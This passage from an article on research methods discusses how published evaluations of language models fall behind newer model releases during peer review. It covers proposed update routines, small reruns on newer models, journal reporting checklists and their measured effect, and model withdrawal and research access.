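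Iacono proposes a routine that continues after publication:

1. Say what kind of claim the paper makes, since this determines how much updating it needs.
2. Publish a list of "Model Facts", including the model, means of access, test dates, settings and tools.
3. When the journal accepts the paper, add a note on relevant releases since the tests and the conclusions they might affect.
4. If the central claim is important and likely to change, choose in advance a small set of cases to rerun on a newer model.
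5. Leave the original analysis intact and publish the rerun as a dated supplement or new version, whatever it shows.
6. Decide what will trigger the next update, and report results in the past tense with the model and date.

Iacono followed the routine in his own audit. He stopped collecting data on 17 July 2026 and added a note about two new Google models ten days later. He didn't rerun anything, because his figures came from the dates and details of published studies, which new models couldn't change.

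The note at acceptance probably offers the most benefit for the least work. One sentence in the paper on Humanity's Last Exam could have told readers that GPT-5.1 was already out. It wouldn't have shown whether the newer model would do better, but it would have answered critics who assume the authors hadn't noticed the release. Iacono has not tested whether any of the six practices helps readers, or whether a small rerun predicts the result of a full one.

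### A small refresh during review

Suppose Model B comes out while the drug interaction study is under review. The authors run 30 of the 100 cases, chosen at random, on Model B, which misses three.

Model B missed three of the 30 interactions in the refresh, or 10%, but with so few cases its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 26%. The range for Model A is about 29% to 48%. The refresh is therefore good evidence that Model B does better on this test, but the problem has not disappeared. Even if Model B had missed none of the 30, its true miss rate could have been nearly 10%.

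The refresh can't show that other developers' models have improved, or that doctors using Model B would prescribe more safely. It also can't explain the improvement. Model B may know more about drugs, or its training data may have included the test cases.

The choice of cases matters as much as their number. Iacono recommends rerunning the cases most likely to change the conclusion, such as difficult cases and serious failures. This is a good way to check whether a particular danger remains, but not a fair way to compare models. If the authors reran only the 38 cases that Model A had missed, the comparison would favour Model B, just as Haya's prompts favoured o1-preview over GPT-4. Even Model A might do better on those cases the second time. Authors could rerun both a random sample and the most serious failures, and report the results separately. Rerunning Model A on the same cases would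 show how much of the apparent improvement is due to chance.

Journals could also limit what referees may request. For example, they could allow only one refresh of the results and apply a cut-off date like ACL Rolling Review's to new models. Authors could then budget for the work.

Faster review would remove only part of the delay. According to Scalene, a newsletter about peer review, the medical journal NEJM AI has developed a process that combines human and AI review and handles selected papers within seven days. At Science, the first decision after review takes a median of 64 days. Cutting that to seven would save 57 of the roughly 246 days from submission to publication, or a little under a quarter.

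### What journals have adopted

JAMA Network Open has had criteria for language model papers since October 2023, which Massachusetts General Hospital's *JAMA Network Open Publishes Criteria for Manuscripts Reporting Clinical Use of AI* summarises. Authors should state the model's version and settings and run each prompt several times. The editors are most interested in current versions, but the journal does not publish comparisons between versions of a language model because they rarely interest non-specialists.

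That last rule works against two of these remedies. A study designed to show a trend across successive models, or a refresh submitted as a separate paper, may look like a comparison of versions. A refresh within the original paper would probably be acceptable. The editors expected their criteria to change as the technology became better understood.

Other journals have published guidelines without necessarily enforcing them. *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (JAMA Network Open, 2025) announced that nine journals, including The Lancet and NEJM AI, had jointly published CHART, a guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Bin Tareaf and colleagues point out that CHART and several older medical guidelines already require authors to identify the model, and argue that journals only need to enforce this at submission.

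VERSIO-AI and Iacono's note at acceptance are still proposals. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest building the three core items into journals' submission forms, where authors could not easily overlook them. Nature, Science and PNAS are not known to have a comparable rule for AI evaluations.

### Do checklists change what authors report?

The most direct evidence is discouraging. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 246 radiology papers published between November 2022 and December 2024. It compared papers from before and after 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist for medical studies of language models, was published.

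| Detail reported | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Date of access | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Full prompts | 51.6% | 30.3% |

The small changes in reporting of version and date could easily be chance, while the fall in reporting of full prompts was statistically significant. But the later period lasted only five months, and many of its papers must have been written, and probably submitted, before the checklist existed. Suh and colleagues therefore show that the checklist had no quick effect, but not whether it worked later.

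Reporting has improved on some broader measures. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the share of medical records identifying the model studied rose from 38.4% in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026, though an access date or a single setting could count instead of a version. Gringras and Salahshoor used a stricter standard and found that 0.6% of full texts from 2023 reported every relevant setting, compared with 3% in 2026. They found no clear trend in how often authors gave a test date. These figures don't show that checklists caused the improvement.

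Even perfect compliance would not make old evidence current. A fully documented 2023 test of GPT-4 is easier to interpret and repeat than a vague one, but readers learn nothing new from it about the models people use in late 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor do not estimate how much their proposals would narrow the capability gap. They plan to repeat the audit in 2028 but acknowledge that linking any change to the checklist would need a separate study.

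### Updates after publication

Iacono suggests using preprints for the latest results and journal review for claims meant to last. One drawback is that people keep citing old versions of a preprint. In September, for example, Gringras and Salahshoor dropped an estimate from their audit on the effect of peer review, so anyone who quotes the April version may repeat it.

A public results page, such as Scale AI's ranking for Humanity's Last Exam, can add a new model within days. This works best when a program grades the answers, but someone still has to pay for the tests and maintain the page. If the owner overwrites old scores without archiving them, readers lose the record of how earlier models scored.

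Gringras and Salahshoor also offer a free tool, FRONTIERLAG, that takes a paper's DOI (its permanent identifier) and shows how far the tested model was behind the frontier. Readers can use it to spot studies that need checking, but not to determine whether a finding still holds.

Reusable code makes that check easier. Bin Tareaf and colleagues published the code for their whole analysis, so others can repeat it as new papers appear. Code for testing models is harder to reuse, because newer models may not accept the same settings. OpenAI's o1, for instance, does not let users choose the temperature. Authors can state which settings their result depends on, so that others know which ones they can safely change.

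### Withdrawn models and research access

Developers decide how much notice to give before they withdraw a closed model. OpenAI gave about six months for text-davinci-003, and under its 2025 policy Anthropic promised at least 60 days for its public models. The median paper at Science takes 184 days to be accepted, so a developer could announce and complete a withdrawal while a paper was under review.

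The announcement that a tested model will be withdrawn would be a better trigger for a refresh than the withdrawal itself, which Iacono lists as a possible trigger, because the old and new models can still be run side by side. Authors should also save every answer the model gives. After a withdrawal they can't collect new answers, but they can mark the old ones again with a new method. This would help in cases like the Nature Medicine study of clinical tools, where the models and the graders changed together.

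Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes it possible to bring back a retired model, but it doesn't give researchers a right to use it in the meantime.

Research access programmes mainly reduce the cost of testing. In 2025, OpenAI offered researchers up to $1,000 in API credits and reviewed applications every three months. Gringras and Salahshoor's earlier estimate implies that one test on a frontier reasoning model costs $500 to $5,000, so the credits would cover only the low end of that range. A three-month wait is longer than the two months Nature Human Behaviour gave the theory of mind team to revise its paper. The credits also come from the company whose model the researchers want to test.

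Gringras and Salahshoor would rather have research funders pay for access. They warn that otherwise only a few rich laboratories with close ties to industry could end up testing the strongest models, while independent academics are left with older models that are free to use. Grant money would not help researchers who work without grants, and the audit does not show how many such researchers there are.
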